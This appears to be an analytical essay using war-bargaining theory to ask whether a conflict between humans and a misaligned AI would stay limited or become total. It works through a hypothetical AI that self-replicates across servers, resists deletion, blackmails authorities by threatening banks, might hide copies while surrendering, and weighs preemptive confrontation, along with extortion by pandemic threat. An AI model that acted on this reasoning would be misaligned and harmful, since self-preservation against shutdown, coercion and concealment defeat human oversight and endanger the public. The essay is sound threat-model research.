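# Limited coercion or total war: how an open conflict between humans and a misaligned AI might escalate

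## What the question is and the theory of war it uses

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the people who built it or live with it. A rogue AI acts outside human control and against its operators' intentions. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, complains that the best-known writers on the danger focus on an AI that carries out its assigned objective in an unforeseen way, and neglect one that comes to see humans as a threat and deliberately tries to eliminate them. A smaller literature deals with open conflict, using tools that come mostly from the study of war between states. No such conflict has happened, so claims about it are based on argument and on models built for other cases.

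Suppose a developer discovers that one of its AI models has copied itself onto rented servers in several countries. The AI writes to the developer and the government, demanding that they stop deleting the copies and leave it a fixed amount of computing power. It threatens to disable the payment systems of two large banks if they refuse. The authorities can threaten to cut the electricity to the data centres where they know copies are running, but they don't know of every site. Each side can hurt the other, and both know it, but neither can end the conflict with one move. Neither has yet given way or attacked in full. The question is how far the fighting would go from this standoff if nobody found a settlement.

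Hostile steps in such a standoff fall into four levels.

| Level | What it is | What the AI might do | What the authorities might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A brief act, nearly harmless, that shows what a side could do | Freeze one bank's card payments for five minutes at an announced time | Cut power to one data centre for an hour |
| Blackmail | A threat of larger harm, tied to a demand | Announce that payments will stop on Friday unless the deletions stop | Announce that every known site will go dark unless the AI reveals the others |
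| Partial disruption | Real, continuing harm to part of what the other side needs, while more stays in reserve | Keep both banks offline | Keep the known sites dark |
| Last resort | A step so costly to the side taking it that it makes sense only when the alternative is worse | Disable a grid that its own copies run on | Shut down the national grid |

### Force and the power to hurt

These levels sort acts by how much harm they do and to whom, but much of the theory also depends on what the acts are for. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Schelling distinguished two uses of force. Brute force takes what a side wants, or holds what it already has, without the opponent's cooperation. Coercion hurts the opponent, or threatens to, until the opponent chooses to give way. In one of Schelling's examples, from the American frontier,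 hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the suffering might have looked much the same.

Cutting the power to a data centre can likewise be either brute force or coercion. If the authorities do it to get rid of the copies running there, it is brute force, and success depends on how many copies they reach. If they do it to make the AI give up its remaining locations, it is coercion, and success depends on what the AI expects to lose next. Brute force succeeds when a side uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because an opponent who has already lost everything has no reason to comply.

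Unlike brute force, coercion works only if the opponent has something to lose, understands what would satisfy the side making the threat, and believes that complying will spare it. The two sides' interests also cannot be completely opposed, because if one side simply enjoyed the other's losses, there would be nothing to trade. Schelling gives the example of drivers at a crossroads, who threaten each other with a collision. The threat relies on the other driver valuing his car or his limbs, so it is useless against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, a threat to delete an AI's copies can coerce it only if losing them would set back its goals, and the theory cannot be used to determine whether that is true of a given system.

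Coercive threats come in two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an opponent from acting. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced in *The Art of Commitment*, is a threat meant to make an opponent act, or undo something already done. The standoff contains both. "Touch the banks and we cut your power" is deterrence. The authorities set the terms and can then wait indefinitely, since the AI has to make the next move. The AI's demand for computing power is compellence, which is harder to achieve. It needs a deadline, or the other side can keep putting off compliance. Often the threatening side must also begin the harm and continue it until the opponent acts, so it must be able to bear the harm's effects on itself for that long.

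Compellence also needs a more convincing promise than deterrence does. A deterrent threat is reassuring in itself, because nothing happens as long as the opponent stays put, and each quiet day confirms this. Someone who gives ground under a compellent threat wants to know why another demand won't follow. In the standoff, the authorities would want that assurance when handing over a first block of servers, and the AI would want it when revealing a first location.

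Pressure can build gradually. Schelling observed that landlords seldom throw tenants out by force; they turn off the water and electricity and let the discomfort grow. This leaves the decision with the other side and creates no single moment that demands a violent response. Authorities would apply this kind of pressure by rationing a data centre's electricity, but blacking out every known site in one night would be a sudden blow, even if they intended it as a bargaining move.

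### Limited and total war

In a limited war, a side holds back means it could use or aims it could pursue, usually to improve a later settlement. In a total war, each side tries to remove the other's ability to resist. The philosopher Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, draws much the same distinction and treats the two as ends of a wide spectrum. According to Fearon's (2021) summary, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz made a similar distinction long before, between "absolute war", a fight to the finish, and "real war", in which the possibility of such a fight presses the combatants to negotiate.

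A limited war can still be severe. The Korean War killed tens of thousands of soldiers and fully engaged two of the world's largest countries. It was limited because each side held back from things it could have done. Schelling pointed out that no one used nuclear weapons, attacked Chinese territory, or even bombed airfields on the United Nations side of the line.

The same chapter explains why restraint during a war, rather than after it, became so important. In the two world wars, an army generally had to beat the opposing army before it could do anything decisive to the people behind it. The worst violence against civilians could wait until after victory, and the losing side usually surrendered before it happened. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's cities without first winning a battle, so any restraint had to come during the war. An AI that could stop a country's payments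 without first defeating its army would be in a similar position, on whatever scale its abilities allowed, so the humans in the example could not count on a front line to keep the early harm small.

### The bargaining model

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), sets out the standard way to think about why two sides that can hurt each other fail to settle. Both sides lose something by fighting, and both know this beforehand. Whatever division of the prize they end up with, they would have been better off agreeing to it at the start. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from a deal that both preferred, and it isn't enough to show that each side hoped to gain.

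The version below uses the notation of *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), which Goldstein also adopts. The AI is side A, and the authorities are side B. The prize is all the computing power in dispute, and it has a value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting also destroys a share d of the prize, whoever wins.

A's expected return from fighting is p(1 − d). A will therefore accept any settlement that gives it a larger share than that.

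B's expected return from fighting is (1 − p)(1 − d). If a settlement gives A the share x, B keeps 1 − x. B will accept if 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d), which means x must be less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Any share for A between those two limits beats fighting for both sides. This is the bargaining range:

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The upper limit minus the lower limit is d, the amount that fighting would destroy and a settlement saves. The settlements in the range are the different ways of sharing that saving.

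Put in numbers. If the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), each side's expected return from fighting is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The AI will take anything above 0.4. The authorities also want more than 0.4 for themselves, so they will let the AI have anything below 0.6. Every division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than a fight. (Goldstein's text prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's expected return from fighting and not the most that B would concede. With these numbers the range would shrink to the single point 0.4.)

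Fearon's own example has a wider bargaining range. Two people can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The range is $40 wide because the two together spend $40 on fighting, which is two-fifths of the prize, while the evenly matched sides in the previous paragraph lose only a fifth in total.

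The range exists whatever the initial division. If the AI currently has a tenth of the disputed computing power, it would rather fight than keep that share, since fighting is worth 0.4 to it. But authorities who know both p and d do better to raise its share to 0.4 and keep 0.6 than to fight for an expected 0.4. In the model, authorities with full information and no worry about broken promises always do better to make the concession, however large. Powell thinks this gives a strange reading of some history. Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to satisfy him. People who learned more about a misaligned AI's aims might react in the same way.

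The result depends on three assumptions that Fearon spells out. The first is that both sides know there is a true probability that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ. The second is that the prize can be divided, and computing power can be divided very finely. The third is that neither side likes risk, meaning that neither prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. This is harder to apply to an AI, because Fearon defends it by noting that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and we can't assume that an AI's goals would make it cautious in that way. Powell argues that there is a range of deals both sides would prefer to war even when a side likes risk or the prize can't be divided, because both sides still lose something by fighting, and that the difficulty is then getting them to keep to a deal.

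That leaves two standard reasons why bargaining fails. The sides may disagree about p. If the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while the authorities put it at 0.5, the AI will demand at least 0.64 and the authorities will concede at most 0.6. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to fighting but can't reach one because one side can't be trusted to keep it. For instance, that side may expect to be much stronger next year.

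The model treats war as a single lottery, after which one side has everything. Every war in it is therefore total, so the model in this form can explain why fighting starts but not where it stops. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objected that nearly all wars end because the states fighting them agree to stop while they could still go on, so fighting should be treated as part of the bargaining process. If Wagner is right, the two sides have a reason to settle after each round of fighting, because stopping would save what the next round would destroy. In the standoff, they would still have that reason after a week of dead payment systems and dark data centres. The conflict would become total only if whatever blocked a deal at the start kept blocking it, or if something new blocked it instead.

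### How equal the sides must be, and who they are

This reasoning applies only if both sides have some power to hurt each other, but they do not need equal chances of winning. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lectures on theories of war, works through the case of a side that is certain to lose. In the notation above, suppose p = 1, so that the AI is sure to win, and d is still 0.2. Fighting would bring the AI 0.8, and the authorities could still hold out for anything up to 0.2, because that is how much damage they could do to the AI while losing.

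If the AI is sure to win and the fight would destroy only a thousandth of the prize, the authorities have only that thousandth to bargain over, and the AI has little reason to negotiate. Goldstein therefore restricts the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, a wide range between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems so strong that the model is no longer useful. "Power" here means whatever a side can bring to a conflict, such as cyberattacks, drones or biological weapons, so a system could score highly on reasoning tests and still have little power.

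Humans can have leverage over a stronger AI if it depends on them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that is stronger than humans and wants what they produce. In this model, humans can make theft unprofitable if they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a more general condition. Humans keep leverage over an AI that does not care about them only while it depends on what they supply, or while they can inflict losses that are large relative to what it can produce. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni also warns against treating peace as success. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed. An agreement inside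 the bargaining range might therefore prevent a war and still leave people worse off than they are now.

"The AI" could be one very capable system, many copies of the same model acting together, as in the example, or a coalition of different systems with some arrangement among themselves. Goldstein says the AIs would not need a state or a government to fight a war, since most wars are civil wars, and loosely coordinated systems might fight something like a guerrilla campaign from inside existing countries. Goldstein thinks the structure of the game matters more than that of the players, and that one model can cover all these cases.

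That is probably too simple where promises are concerned. Powell describes a mechanism in which fighting breaks out only because factions inside a state cannot commit to a division among themselves, so it would not happen if each state were a single actor. Copies of the AI that have run separately for months, on different servers and with different information, might not all honour a deal that one of them made. The human side is no more unified, since the developer, the data centre owners and several governments would each control part of what the AI wanted, and any one of them could spoil an agreement by cutting the power.

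People who have thought about such a conflict give three main answers to how far it would go. The first is that it would become total, because AIs and humans would lack the shared stopping places, or focal points, that help states limit their wars, and each side would end up trying to disable the other completely. The second is that it would stay limited, because each side would still hold things that the other needed or feared to lose, and would gain more by threatening them than by destroying them. The third is that there would be no contest to limit, because an AI capable of defeating humanity would not attack until it was sure of winning outright.

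## The case that the conflict would become total

Goldstein gives the most developed argument that the conflict would become total. Much of it concerns why humans and AIs would fight at all. Goldstein argues that they would misjudge each other's strength and that humans would expect the AIs to become much stronger later. The fighting would then spread, on this account, because the two sides would lack focal points. The case is stronger if it also includes a mechanism that political scientists have studied in wars between states, by which the expected growth in the AIs' power can push the war towards unlimited aims.

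### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about their chances of winning, first because an AI's ability to fight is hard to measure. Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but nobody knows how to turn a share of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. Developers train a model without writing its plans, so they have little insight into how it would fight, and a model that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. The weapons would also be unfamiliar, since a weapon that kills people, such as a nerve agent, does nothing to a server. There is little record of conflict over control of large parts of the internet. Humans and AIs also have no earlier war to learn from, whereas states often fight over land they have fought over before, which gives them some idea of what to expect.

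Goldstein admits that uncertainty alone doesn't produce disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Their estimates might differ because AIs and humans draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may also be overconfident. Goldstein expects some decision-makers to see AIs as docile tools that nobody needs to bargain with, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 1. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, such people expect to get 0.8 from a war, so they will concede at most 0.2. An AI that put its own chance of winning above a quarter would refuse, because it would expect to get more than 0.2 by fighting.

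Bluffing makes this worse, because each side gains by seeming stronger than it is, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows much about the AI's abilities. In the standoff, the AI might claim to have copies in thirty countries when it has them in three.

These are good reasons to expect a war to start, but weaker reasons to expect it to become total, because fighting shows each side how strong the other is. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) asks why a few wars between states become so much worse than the rest, and argues that wars caused by disagreement about strength limit themselves. At least one side does worse than it expected and lowers its demands until a settlement is possible. Intense fighting speeds this up, so such a war can be long or intense but not both. Weisiger's examples include the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq made rapid concessions once it saw its mistake. Powell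 quotes Fearon making a similar point about civil wars, that after a few years the fighters understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well, so ignorance can't explain why they keep fighting.

An AI might be an exception. If it acquires more hardware or a better version of itself during the war, what the authorities learned about it in the first week may be wrong by the fifth. The disagreement would then persist, but only because the AI's power kept changing, which is itself a cause of war.

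### Expected growth in the AI's power

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs to become more powerful over time. First, each tenfold increase in data or computing power has brought a predictable gain in accuracy, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Third, AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, so each advance could speed up the next. Humans who expected this would have little reason to trust a settlement, because the AI could later use its greater strength to take back what it had conceded. They might prefer a preventive war, attacking now because they expect the AI to be stronger later.

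A two-period example shows when the humans would go to war. The prize is worth 1 in each period. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the prize in both, and fighting destroys 20% of it. If there is no war, the humans can have the whole prize in the first period, which is the most the AI could give them. In the second period the AI is stronger and dictates terms, so it leaves them only what they could expect from fighting then.

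| | Humans' chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | Humans' chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 |
| Peace, first period | 1 | 1 |
| Peace, second period | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Peace, total | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Result | Humans attack | A settlement exists |

In the first case, the humans attack even though a better outcome exists for everyone. War now is worth only 0.16 to the AI, so it would be willing to promise the humans 1.5 out of the total of 2. But they would have to collect 0.5 of that in the second period, when the AI could get 0.72 for itself by fighting, and nothing would force it to keep its promise. The most it could credibly leave them in the second period is 0.28. That would raise the value of peace for the humans to 1.28, which is still less than the 1.44 they would get from war now.

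Two periods make peace look better than it would over a longer time, because the humans enjoy the whole prize for half of the game. Suppose that in the second case the AI leaves them as much as it credibly can, which is 0.44 in every period after the first. War is worth 0.56 per period, so it becomes the better choice once the game lasts five periods (2.80 against 2.76). Powell's general result for patient players and a long horizon is that the declining side attacks if

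(fall in its chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

where d is the share that fighting destroys. When d is 0.2, any fall greater than 0.25 leads to war, so the drop from 0.7 to 0.3 does too. But if fighting would destroy half of the prize, the fall would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The power-shift argument therefore depends heavily on fighting being cheap for what it wins, and an AI and humans who needed each other might find it very expensive.

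In this model, the humans attack. The AI has a strong incentive to keep the peace while it grows, although Goldstein notes that it might foresee their attack and strike first. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, class Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states, and point out that the standard models have trouble explaining why they went to war. Weisiger argues that their leaders went to war because they feared decline. An AI that was losing copies every week might likewise see itself as declining, whatever humans thought about its future.

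An advantage to striking first works in the same way. Suppose the sides are evenly matched, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, and war leaves 0.8 of the prize intact. Each side then expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from attacking first, and no division of the prize gives both of them that much. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, a side that holds back gives the advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. AIs might make decisions far faster than people can, so this advantage could be large. Weisiger finds that states rarely go to war for this reason unless war was already very likely, but in an open standoff war would already be very likely.

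### Why the aims of such a war grow

Powell's model can't explain why a side would refuse to stop halfway, but Weisiger offers an explanation. A government that fights because it fears decline gains little from a moderate settlement, which would leave it facing the same growing opponent as before the war. It needs a victory large enough to stop that growth, for instance by taking the land that supports the opponent's industry or by replacing the opponent's government. One battle seldom achieves that. Germany feared Russia's growth in 1914, but its surprise victory at Tannenberg did nothing about the size of Russia's population. Russia gave up Finland, Poland, Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk only after several more years of defeats.

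Such a government will also take greater risks than usual and is unusually likely to end the war by conquest. In Weisiger's statistical tests, larger shifts in relative strength before a war were associated with more destructive wars, mainly because these wars were so hard to settle. The tests measure past shifts rather than the future shifts that leaders feared, so they are indirect evidence for the motive. The most destructive wars are rare. The median war between states over the past two centuries lasted about four months, while the tenth of wars that were both long and intense account for 86% of all battle deaths.

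Powell describes another motive for trying to eliminate an opponent. A government may prefer to try once to remove the threat rather than pay to deter it every year. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. People living alongside a misaligned AI might have to pay for guards at data centres, inspections of chips and backup systems for banks. Suppose each side expects a payoff of 0.4 from fighting, and a settlement would give humans 0.6. If these precautions cost humans 0.2 in every period, the settlement is no better for them than war, and only complete victory would make the precautions unnecessary. Weisiger doubts that this motive explains modern wars, because a war big enough to make deterrence unnecessary would cost so much.

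According to Weisiger, wars escalate furthest when one side decides that its opponent is aggressive by nature and that no losses will deter it. That side expects any settlement to be only a pause before the next attack, so it demands unconditional surrender and keeps to the demand even when victory is uncertain and would require heavy losses. Weisiger counts four such wars between states since 1816: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the Iran–Iraq War, and the European and Pacific wars within the Second World War. In Weisiger's account, all four began with an attack by a side that feared decline. The side under attack did not intend to do what the attacker feared, so it took the stated fear for an excuse.

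The Paraguayan War is especially useful because Paraguay's two main opponents can be compared. Its ruler, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil and Argentina because he feared their growing strength and developing alliance. Weisiger concludes that he was right about Argentina's intentions and wrong about Brazil's. Argentina was willing to negotiate but Brazil refused, and Paraguay probably lost more than half of its population. In the Crimean War, by contrast, Russia understood why Britain feared it and stayed open to talks.

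Officials facing a rogue AI might decide that their enemy is implacable more readily than Brazil did. Calling an AI misaligned already attributes the problem to its goals, whatever its circumstances. If it disabled two banks because it feared deletion, many officials would probably see the attack as confirmation that it was implacable and demand that it give up every copy of itself. But the attack wouldn't show this. Weisiger's implacable enemy is one that the prospect of losses cannot deter, and an AI with very strange goals might still concede a great deal to keep its hardware.

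Four wars are also a small basis for a prediction, and Weisiger does not say that preventive wars must be terrible. The conventional phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive and short, but it aimed to remove a government completely, so it counts as total by the definition used here. Weisiger's cases therefore support the claim that humans would have unlimited aims more strongly than they support the claim that the war would be long or deadly.

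### Why a surrender would be hard to accept

Suppose the AI is losing and offers to surrender. It gives the authorities a list of forty sites that hold its copies, and they wipe them all. They can check every site on the list, but not whether the list is complete. An AI that had kept one copy back would hand over the same list, so the list does little to show that no copies remain. One missing copy would also matter far more than one missing soldier, because it can make thousands more.

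The 2003 Iraq war shows how hard it can be to prove that nothing is hidden. Weisiger writes that Saddam Hussein apparently felt unable to show convincingly that Iraq had no programme for weapons of mass destruction, because that would also have shown Iran how weak he was. An AI that had lost its last hidden copy would have a similar reason to keep the loss secret while it was still bargaining, because the possibility of hidden copies might be most of its remaining leverage.

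The authorities could instead leave some copies running and try to confirm that these no longer had any reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) explains why this would be difficult. An inspector would have to work out how well the AI could do under its best plan, both with and without a takeover. When the AI sees only part of its situation, the time and memory needed for that calculation can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. This is a worst-case result. Saklakov grants that practical problems often have a structure that makes them easier, and that tests in closed environments may help with particular questions.

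The authorities may not need to find every last copy of the AI. A stored copy can do nothing until it has hardware to run on, so they could aim to keep the AI short of computing power and tolerate some uncertainty about whether copies remain in storage. This more limited aim would make sense only if they could find large amounts of running hardware more reliably than they could find a file.

### A game of trust or preemption

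Saklakov's main result concerns the choice between peace and an attack. An AI earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. In each period there is a chance s that humans will shut it down for good. The AI can also confront the humans, which costs it C once, always succeeds and removes the risk permanently. It values a reward one period ahead at γ times the same reward now, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient. The two courses are worth:

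Cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

Confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − C

Saklakov defines the AI's incentive to confront as the value of confronting minus the value of cooperating. With γ = 0.99 and s = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the AI gains by confronting if the cost, C, is below about 49 periods of reward. For a less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and s = 0.1, that threshold is less than 4 periods.

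The humans then choose whether to trust the AI or preempt it by shutting it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Saklakov's condition for conflict is that the AI's incentive is zero or positive, meaning that it loses nothing by fighting. The humans foresee an attack and strike first, and the AI, expecting this, has no reason to hold back. If the incentive is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. (At exactly zero the condition seems too strong, because the AI would gain nothing by abandoning cooperation. With a positive incentive the conclusion holds.)

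A more serious difficulty is that the AI's payoff from cooperating with humans who trust it still includes the risk that they will shut it down. If they left it running, s would be 0. With γ = 0.99, cooperating would then be worth 100 and confronting 99 − C, so the AI would do worse by fighting even if C were 0. In this model, its only motive for fighting is the risk that humans will shut it down. Humans therefore face a commitment problem, because the authorities would need the AI to believe their promise not to delete it when they have already been deleting copies during the standoff.

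Like Powell's model, the game assumes that any conflict is total, so it also doesn't show how far a conflict would go. Confrontation is a single irreversible act that always succeeds. The AI can't freeze one bank's payments and wait for a response, and the humans can't shut down just one data centre.

### Whether a preventive attack has to be total

Expected growth can lead to total war only if the authorities also believe they can't stop the growth by destroying something they can find. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein cites the strike as an example of how power shifts cause conflict, but Israel only destroyed a building and did not try to conquer Iraq or replace its government. Some analysts credit the strike with delaying an Iraqi bomb, while others argue that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret programme.

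In 2003 fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons led to an invasion because, as Weisiger puts it, only occupation and a new regime could address that fear. Israel in 1981 had seen the danger in a particular building, which it could destroy, while the United States saw it in a government that it thought was concealing its weapons work. A strike on an AI's computing power could stay limited if the AI's growth depended on a few large data centres whose locations the authorities knew. If they expected it to keep growing somewhere else, each strike would give them a reason for another. The less favourable view of the 1981 strike also suggests a risk that an AI that lost its known sites would put more effort into hidden ones.

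A limited victory may also need constant enforcement. After the First World War, France wanted to annex the Rhineland or make it independent, so that Germany could not threaten France again. Its allies opposed this, and France settled for keeping German forces out of the region. Weisiger thinks the harsher terms would have made it much harder for Hitler to rebuild Germany as a threat to Europe. If authorities left an AI with a capped amount of computing power, they would similarly have to enforce the cap for as long as they feared the AI.

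The growth must also come too suddenly for the two sides to adjust. Powell describes a 1996 model by Fearon in which two sides bargain over territory that makes its holder stronger. Fearon showed that the sides never fight as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power, even though each concession weakens the giver and can invite another demand. The rising side takes a little at a time, and always leaves the other just as well off as it would be if it fought. War requires a jump in power, such as one side capturing a mountain pass that gives it a military advantage. In Powell's version, where fighting always destroys a fixed share d of the prize, the jump must be at least d / (1 − d) to make war certain, or 0.25 when fighting destroys a fifth.

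Computing power resembles this kind of territory, because an AI with more of it could probably do more. The authorities might therefore avoid war by handing it over in small blocks, though in Fearon's model they would end up no better off than if they had fought at the start. Goldstein thinks no compromise is possible over an AI's right to improve itself, because even limited self-improvement would shift power a little. But small shifts are the kind that the sides in Fearon's model can bargain over. An off switch is harder to divide, since humans either can turn the AI off or can't. Fearon's result also assumes that power shifts through concessions, so it gives less reason to expect peace with an AI that makes sudden advances whatever anyone concedes.

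The total-war view also needs to explain why the fighting would not stop partway. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that any explanation of war must also explain peace, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that accounts based on commitment problems did not do so. If the AI's expected growth makes every settlement worthless at the start of the war, it should still do so months later, yet most wars end in a settlement. Weisiger answers that a preventive war can stop once the attacker has prevented the shift in power, or once the shift has happened or can no longer be prevented. López became more willing to negotiate after repeated defeats showed that Paraguay would not get the victories it wanted. Humans who saw that they could no longer stop an AI's growth would likewise lose their preventive reason to keep fighting, and would do better to accept whatever terms the AI still had a reason to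 offer.

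## The case that the conflict would stay limited

The opposing view starts from the bargaining model's premise that fighting destroys part of what both sides want. Its supporters mostly use this premise to argue that humans and AIs wouldn't go to war at all. But the destruction continues for as long as they fight, so both sides have a motive to stop early. The view also draws on the theory of bargaining during war, in which a small fight can remove the disagreement that caused it, and on AIs' dependence on people for electricity and chips.

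### War wastes what both sides want

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the argument in April 2024, in comments on a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. The post shared a paper in which Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because taking power would help with a large range of goals. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would apply to large countries, whose goals also differ from everyone else's, yet they don't usually try to take over the world. Barnett thinks this is mainly because war is risky and wastes resources, so a powerful group normally gets more by trading and compromising.

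On this account, the parties' values matter little. Simple economic models assume that people care nothing about strangers, which amounts to complete misalignment, yet they don't predict war as the normal state of affairs. Barnett compares AIs with genetically engineered humans, or human minds copied onto computers, who become far more capable than ordinary people. In Barnett's experience, most people expect such beings to trade with everyone else. In the models, the parties keep the peace because of what they would lose by fighting, whereas people who worry about AI tend to attribute the expected trade to shared values.

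*Freeing Thucydides* goes further and argues that even agents whose goals exclude each other would prefer a lottery with the right odds to a destructive fight. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, tossing a coin for all the computing power is worth 0.5 to each of them, while war is worth 0.4. The exception is an agent that values the other side's losses for their own sake, because it doesn't see the destruction as waste. An AI could have very strange goals without being spiteful in this way. A harder problem is that the loser of the toss would have to hand over everything while it could still fight.

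As Wagner stressed, the sides can still settle after a war has begun. If a week of outages has destroyed 5% of the prize and a fight to the finish would destroy a fifth of the rest, stopping still saves 19% of the original prize, almost as much as settling at the start would have. Leventoğlu and Slantchev estimate that about 65% of wars between states end in a negotiated settlement. That figure shows that governments often stop before one side collapses, but it doesn't measure how early they stop.

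Wei Dai, replying to Barnett in the same discussion, doubted that the theory deserves so much trust. The simplest model predicts that rational agents will settle, but people fight wars anyway, and economists haven't agreed on why. Dai's example is an AI that puts its chance of winning at 99% while humans put theirs at 50%, so their combined demands exceed what there is to divide. Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible but denied that it was the default. Goldstein credits an exchange between Barnett and Dai with partly inspiring the paper that makes the case for war.

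Dung replied that a single agent that cared nothing for other people and had enough power would plausibly try to take control, whatever loosely organised groups do. Barnett had already pointed out that some sets of people hold more than 99% of the world's wealth and could rule everyone else if they acted together. They don't act together because nobody coordinates them, and AIs might be just as divided. Barnett's point is more reassuring about a world of many competing AIs than about the standoff, where the AI consists of copies of one model that already share a demand.

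In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) applied the argument to misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over. An AI with roughly human abilities that wanted only to make paperclips would risk deactivation if it stole or used violence, and then it would make no paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could buy them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the settlement could amount to extortion, with an AI demanding money in return for not releasing a pandemic. Both sides would prefer payment to the pandemic, but the same AI or another one could soon demand far more. Byrnes added that if an AI couldn't safely make the threat in public, it might start a pandemic in secret and profit from it.

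Repeated extortion would still be a limited conflict, though humans would keep meeting the AI's demands only as long as doing so brought them some peace. The possibility of a secret attack is a stronger objection to the view that the conflict would stay limited. An AI that gains from the harm itself, rather than from threatening it, has no reason to withhold it. But an attack would be harder to keep secret in an open standoff, because the authorities would suspect the AI as soon as an outbreak began.

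### A small fight can settle the disagreement

If the two sides disagree about who would win a total war, they can learn more through limited fighting. Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of student notes on *Bargaining and War*, quotes a comparison of limited fighting to an experiment that tests each side's hypothesis about how a total war would end. An operation can therefore aim to change what the enemy expects, even if it does nothing to bring about the enemy's defeat.

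Suppose a strong AI would have a 0.7 chance of winning a total war and a weak AI would have a 0.3 chance. The AI knows which type it is, but the authorities know only that there is a one in four chance that it is strong. Total war would destroy a fifth of the disputed computing power, so fighting is worth an expected 0.56 of the original total to a strong AI and 0.24 to a weak one. Either type would therefore accept a 0.6 share instead of fighting, but only a weak AI would accept 0.25.

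| Step | What happens | Authorities' estimate that the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The AI asks for 0.6, and the authorities offer 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small disruption | The AI names a bank and a date, and stops the bank's payments for that day despite every effort to restore them | 0.25 before the attempt |
| Update | The authorities judge that a strong AI would succeed nine times in ten, and a weak one only once in ten | 0.75 |
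| Settlement | The authorities offer 0.6, and the AI accepts | 0.75 |

The new estimate comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75

It changes which offer is best for the authorities. Conceding 0.6 leaves them 0.4 whatever the AI is like. If they offer 0.25, a weak AI accepts and they keep 0.75, but a strong AI refuses, and total war against it is worth only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to them. Treating any refusal as total war, the low offer is worth:

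Before the disruption: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.62

After the disruption: 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.37

The humans were right to offer little at first and to offer more now. The conflict has stopped payments at one bank for a day, instead of becoming a war that would have destroyed a fifth of what the two sides were disputing.

The authorities' reason to give in is to save every later day of payments at that bank and all the others, since no concession will bring back the lost day. This is why Schelling's point about holding harm in reserve applies here.

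*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models this idea formally. Two sides take turns making offers. Each time one of them rejects an offer, they fight a battle, and a side that takes enough objectives wins everything. If both know the odds of winning a battle, they settle on the first offer without fighting. If one side doesn't know the odds, it learns from the battles and the bargaining. Battles are an imprecise guide, but their results are hard to fake. Offers and refusals can reveal more, although a side may choose them to mislead. Slantchev also describes a model by Powell in which only the uninformed side makes offers. That side raises its offers step by step, so weak opponents settle early and strong ones hold out.

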